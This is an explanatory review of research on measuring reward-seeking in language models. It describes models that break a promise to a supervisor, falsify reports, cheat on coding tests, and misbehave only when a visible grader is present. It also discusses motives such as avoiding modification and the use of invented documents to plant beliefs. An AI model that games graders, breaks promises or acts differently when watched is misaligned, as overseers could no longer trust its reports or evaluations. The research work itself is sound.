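A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts, because it can leave out what influenced the action or mention a grader that had no effect. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs.

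Two copies of a model train on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the copies have no such behavior to imitate. Both copies then do the same coding tasks.

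The method includes a second party because an earlier version failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. A model could likewise treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users want. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules out that explanation.

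The result is a gap in log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of answers with some feature, such as single quotation marks, from the copy that believes the grader prefers that feature and the other party doesn't, and $p_2$ is the share from the copy that believes the reverse. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

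To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps pointed to the right party in almost every case, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way, and this version had learned its role the least well of the three.

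They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over users, over the leadership and over a fictional European law grew during training. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

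The gap measures the grader's influence relative to another party's. Suppose each party's preference shifts the log-odds up or down by a weight, $w_G$ for the grader and $w_D$ for the other party. The gap is then $2(w_G - w_D)$, so it would grow even if $w_G$ stayed constant and the other parties' weights fell. Højmark and colleagues included the fictional law as a party that should matter little when a model writes code. If its weight was close to zero all along, the growing gap between it and the grader must come from an increase in $w_G$.

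A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

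In each case, the documents described the leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break the promise. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents said the leadership cared more about finished tasks. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

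Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or reasoning for longer and so having more chances to recall them, and found none adequate. Better recall should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and the law. Some odd behaviour of released models does look like fixed habits that once earned reward in training, but a fixed habit wouldn't switch between single and double quotation marks according to what the model believes about its grader.

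Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on the tests in their coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than specific ways to cheat.

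### A failed replication and other evidence

The finding that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one company's model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not replicate the effect. Both results could be right, since the two models were trained very differently. A null result from this method is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked, and they warn that a failure on a new model may mean only that the model didn't absorb the documents.

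The Olmo results suggest that a model can reason more about tests without siding more with its grader. RLVR made Olmo 3 write more often about being in an evaluation, but vigji found no sign that it made the model favour its grader.

Anthropic has looked for representations of graders in the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5. Readers discussing *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quote the company's report, which says that the model often represented a grader without writing about one. Mostly this looked like a passive belief that grading would happen, but in some cases the model seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model received less reward and lost some stylistic habits that graders encourage, but they saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The representation therefore affected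 the model's behaviour, though the measured effects were mostly superficial.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including many that rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

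This supports Højmark and colleagues' decision to treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, but it doesn't explain why the grader has this effect. The model may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have learned that requests with a grader attached are exercises with no real consequences.

### How training could spread these behaviours

Selection offers a way to explain such changes without first deciding what a model wants. Suppose that $z$ is 1 for answers that reason about a grader and 0 for all others. An update to the weights multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $w$, whose average under the old model is 1. The share of answers that reason about a grader then changes by

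$$\bar z_{\text{new}} - \bar z_{\text{old}} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z).$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If an update makes these answers 10% more likely relative to the rest, their share grows by 0.2 percentage points when it starts at 2%, but by 1.6 points when it starts at 20%. Twenty-seven such updates would raise it from 2% to about 21%, so a modest advantage can make a rare behaviour common.

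A behaviour can covary with reward without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small tabular policy in which reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, and added a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, closely following the Price equation. So a rise in reasoning about graders doesn't prove that the reasoning helped the model earn reward. It may have spread because it tended to occur in answers that were good for other reasons.

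Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a broader framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking prevails if the tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

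This is because a local trick is reinforced only in the tasks where it works. If the same number of updates covers 100 kinds of task instead of one, each trick gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while guessing what the grader wants can be reinforced in all of them. The recurrent bandit agent also learned to respond to its rewards because its training tasks varied.

But working out what the user wants is also useful in every task, so variety alone doesn't favour the grader over the user. The difference between them affects the reward only in tasks where they disagree. The model's initial inclinations also matter. Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model" predicts a model's motivations from how far each one leads to behaviour that training reinforces and how likely it was to begin with.

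### What each method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the displayed reward in a bandit | Whether choices depend on the reading | Using the reading as evidence and wanting a high reading |
| Reading the chain of thought, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did | Written reasoning about a grader | Reasoning that guides the action and reasoning that only accompanies it |
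| Changing beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did | Actions that depend on those beliefs, whether or not the model writes about them | Wanting approval for itself and wanting what approval brings |
| Suppressing the internal representation of a grader | Unwritten awareness that affects behaviour | The same |
| Making a grader visible | Behaviour that appears only under grading | Pleasing the grader and treating the task as an exercise |

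None of these methods can establish that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, with no special reason to expect it over the others.

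These motivations should lead to different behaviour once a grader's score has no consequences. Researchers could use invented documents to convince a model that a grader will still score its work, but that nobody will see the score or train on it. A model that values the score for its own sake should keep pleasing the grader, while one that pleased the grader to avoid being modified should stop. Making the model believe this is difficult. One of the researchers behind the contrastive method expects that false documents may stop working on more capable models, which will be better at noticing that the information doesn't fit with what else they know.
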